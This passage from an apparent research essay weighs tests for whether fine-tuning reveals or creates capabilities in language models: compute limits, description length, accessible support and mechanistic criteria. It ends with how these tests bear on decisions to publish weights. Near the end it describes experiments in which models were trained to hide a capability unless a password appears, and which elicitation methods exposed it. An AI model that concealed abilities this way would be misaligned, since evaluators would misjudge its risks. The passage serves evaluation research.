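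Li and Liu start from the base model's outputs and don't measure training. They define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget. They call fine-tuning elicitation if it makes these behaviours more likely, and creation if it adds new ones to the support.

The budget can decide the verdict by itself. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

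1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 1% in ten attempts and 63% in 1,000, and success is almost certain in 10,000. An evaluator who allows ten attempts would conclude that fine-tuning created the ability, and one who allows 10,000 would conclude that the model already had it. Allowing more attempts also makes it more likely that the model succeeds by luck. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

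Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the budget and on how the evaluator samples and checks answers. They offer it as a way of thinking about a model, without a unique procedure for measuring it. They sort behaviours into those the model produces routinely, those it produces rarely, those behind a "barrier" of unlikely intermediate steps, and those it can't produce at all. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a million attempts, even though no single step is rare. A search that kept good partial solutions would find a full solution far sooner.

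For Li and Liu, crossing a barrier like this is closer to creation. Under a mechanistic criterion, it could count as revealing if the base model had a working mechanism for every step and for passing results between steps. The classifications differ because Li and Liu's approach is about finding whole solutions, while the mechanistic criterion is about the mechanisms that produce them.

Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, makes a related distinction for systems that reason or search while answering. A system's information and tools determine which decisions it could ever make, and its budget determines which of those it can carry out. Liu proves that an upgrade can widen the range of possible decisions while making performance worse at the same budget. Comparing two models at a single budget can therefore mislead us about what changed.

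### Cheap additions and costly reweighting

New facts are the clearest case in which the amount of data and compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to its mechanism. A date of birth within a given century is one of about 36,500 days, so it takes about 15 bits to specify. A 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, so one birthday would take up about a billionth of its capacity. (Storing facts that densely requires about 1,000 exposures to each, so a fact that is small in bits may still need a lot of repetition.) Yet if the person is invented, fine-tuning must have conferred the date.

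No limit on the information in an update can separate this case from revealing. Morris and colleagues trained just 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits, for arithmetic word problems. A limit that allowed an update of that size would also allow one that stored 13 invented birthdays.

EDL can also differ widely between test sets even when the model has stored exactly the same facts. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 invented birthdays at 15 bits each and memorises them all. If the test covers the same people, the final loss is near zero and EDL is about 15,000 bits. If it covers other invented people, the birthdays are no more useful than random labels, so EDL is at most about zero. EDL also gives little weight to a rule that applies to few inputs, even though those inputs might be the dangerous ones. Learning a rule that saves ten bits on one input in a thousand lowers the average loss by only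 0.01 bits.

A few bits can sometimes have a large effect because a more capable model supplied them. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its answers by asking a stronger model yes-or-no questions. With ten bits or fewer, it closed 23 to 72% of the performance gap on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38% on harder ones. This did not involve fine-tuning, but it shows how any test based on small interventions could mislead. Ten answers can single out one of 1,024 possibilities, the small model got a new set for every problem, and the stronger model had to be capable enough to answer the questions.

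RL is the opposite case, in which training takes a lot of compute but may add little. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it produces ten million tokens per success, on average. Most of the compute goes into finding the success, and a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. A compute cutoff could easily classify this training as conferring a capability when the model was only learning to favour solutions it already produced.

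Li and Liu's formula also shows why the resulting jump in performance can look like a new ability. A rare answer overtakes a common one when

(its reward advantage) / β > ln(how many times more likely the common answer was at first).

If the wrong answer started out 1,000 times more likely than the right one and β is 0.1, the right answer becomes the more likely one once its reward exceeds the wrong answer's by more than 0.69. Near that threshold, a small change in the reward or the penalty changes which answer the model usually gives.

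This argument is theoretical and applies while the model stays close to its base. The experimental support comes mainly from studies in which small updates and steering vectors recovered much of RL's benefit. Those studies tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, and in Venhoff and colleagues' work the hybrids fell further behind the trained models as model size increased. It is therefore plausible that a large RL run could mostly change when a model uses its existing mechanisms, but nobody has demonstrated this at the largest scale.

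### Thresholds inside the mechanistic criterion

A mechanistic criterion still needs cutoffs. Someone has to decide how faithful a circuit must be, how large a wrapper can be before it counts as a new mechanism, or how much of the gap an intervention must recover. On the boxes task, Llama's old heads accounted for about 44% of Goat's gain and 38% of FLoat's. With a minimum of 40%, arithmetic training would count as revealing an ability in Goat but conferring one in FLoat, even though both models were trained on the same data and the difference between them is within the noise.

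A defender of these thresholds can reply that the size of a wrapper measures what fine-tuning added to the model, whereas compute measures how much computation the training used. This works well against a limit on compute but less well against EDL, which also tries to measure what training added. A limit on wrapper size also doesn't exclude new facts, because a small block that outputs one invented birthday is a very small wrapper. The criterion has to require that the base model already contained the information behind the answer, which makes it closer to the steps criterion. Even then, researchers have to decide how often changing an intermediate quantity must change the answer as predicted.

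The exact threshold would matter much less if real cases fell into two groups, with recoveries near zero in one and near 100% in the other. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids look a little like this. Across nine pairs of models and three tests, recoveries for models trained with RL alone ranged from 49% to 107%, and every other recovery was at most 32%. Any cutoff between 32% and 49% would therefore sort the models the same way. But the RL recoveries were not all near 100%, and the shares for the boxes task, though they measure something slightly different, fall between 32% and 49%.

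Recovery also depends on the size of the intervention. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the difference between pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A smooth, S-shaped logistic curve fits the relationship across tasks and model families. A rule that requires 80% recovery therefore has to specify how many parameters the intervention may use, and the curve has no break at which to set that limit. Because the parameters were chosen at random, these results also provide little evidence about which mechanism produced the improvement.

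The clearest evidence of two groups is the roughly hundredfold difference between Donoway and colleagues' thresholds for elicitation and teaching. But a large difference was likely, because they compared models that had been taught a skill beforehand with models that hadn't. Half-learned skills would be more informative. Jain and colleagues' counting models would suit this well, since the researchers controlled how much each model practiced counting b's. Measuring EDL, wrapper size and gap recovered across many amounts of practice would show whether the results jump at some point or change gradually.

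### What each test requires

| Test | What evaluators need | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on examples or compute | Training logs and a measure of success | Whether the model learned anything new |
| EDL | The loss before each update and a held-out test loss | How the model improved |
| Accessible support | Many answers from the base model and a way to check them | Abilities that ordinary sampling doesn't bring out |
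| Mechanistic criterion | Both models' weights and a tested account of the mechanism | Mechanisms they don't know how to recognise |

The first two tests are easy enough to run whenever someone fine-tunes a model. The mechanistic criterion takes far more work, and the leading laboratories have been moving away from the kind of research it requires. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned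 behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

These changes reflect what the teams consider urgent as well as what is feasible, and some researchers are more optimistic. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field is still finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, and calls this a working hypothesis. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's methods would work on models with unpublished architectures.

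Clean neurons would make the criterion easier to apply, but they wouldn't be enough, because a catalogue of what each neuron responds to wouldn't show a change in wiring alone, like the one in the network with components A, B and C.

Another tool translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, so it works on a frontier model. For the steps criterion, the descriptions could suggest which intermediate quantities are present before and after fine-tuning. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The describing model can also work out some things for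 itself, as an overly flexible probe can. Researchers would still have to alter the quantity inside each model and see whether the answer changed.

The small-change criterion avoids most of this interpretation, but it can miss a capability the model has. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show a capability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, putting a few examples in the prompt worked fairly well, and steering the model's activations was ineffective. Anyone relying on steering vectors would have wrongly concluded that these models lacked the capability. Ordinary fine-tuning within a fixed budget is a better check for abilities hidden this way.

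### Replacement, combination or degree

The case for replacing cutoffs with the criterion is strongest when the question is what the base model contained. Data and compute are only indirect evidence of that, and a cutoff can give the wrong answer because fine-tuning can teach a model new facts with little of either. But fully replacing cutoffs isn't practical for frontier models yet, especially when the conclusion would be that fine-tuning "conferred" a capability, which is much harder to establish.

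It would also discard information that developers need. If a model lacks one fact that would complete a dangerous procedure, and anyone can teach it that fact in an afternoon, the danger comes from how little fine-tuning is needed. It hardly matters to the developer that the fine-tuning would confer something new.

A combined test keeps both kinds of evidence. It gives four outcomes, which the table illustrates with cases from the literature.

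| | Mostly old mechanisms | New content or mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Word problems after training 13 numbers | One invented birthday |
| Costly | A long RL run that stays near the base model (plausible) | Many thousands of new facts |

For decisions about publishing weights, the sensible rule is to treat a capability as within reach if fine-tuning can produce it with little data and compute, or if the model already has the mechanism for it. When the mechanism already exists, someone may later find an easier way to elicit the capability. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, adding "To" to the prompt produced more than a third of RL's improvement without any training. A developer who knew only how much data and compute the RL run used would have badly overestimated what it takes to improve the model. This rule flags more models, though, and some of the existing mechanisms may have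 no easy trigger. Evaluators could limit the extra work by applying a cutoff first and examining mechanisms only where fine-tuning succeeded but took a lot of data or compute.

The evidence suggests that revealing is better treated as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no question. Recovery rises smoothly with the size of the intervention, arithmetic training on the boxes task drew partly on the old heads, and Li and Liu's categories run in order from elicitation to creation. But a single percentage would combine things that don't share a unit. If a base model can compute f and g but can't pass the result of one to the other, calling the combination "two-thirds revealed" hides what fine-tuning changed. Reporting the parts separately is more useful, and Jang and colleagues' experiment makes this possible for the new capitals and the way the model retrieves them.

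A developer still has to either publish the weights or withhold them, so this approach still needs a cutoff. But the cutoff can depend on how much harm the capability could do. A developer could withhold a model that has half of the mechanism for designing a pathogen and publish one that has nearly all of the mechanism for writing sonnets.
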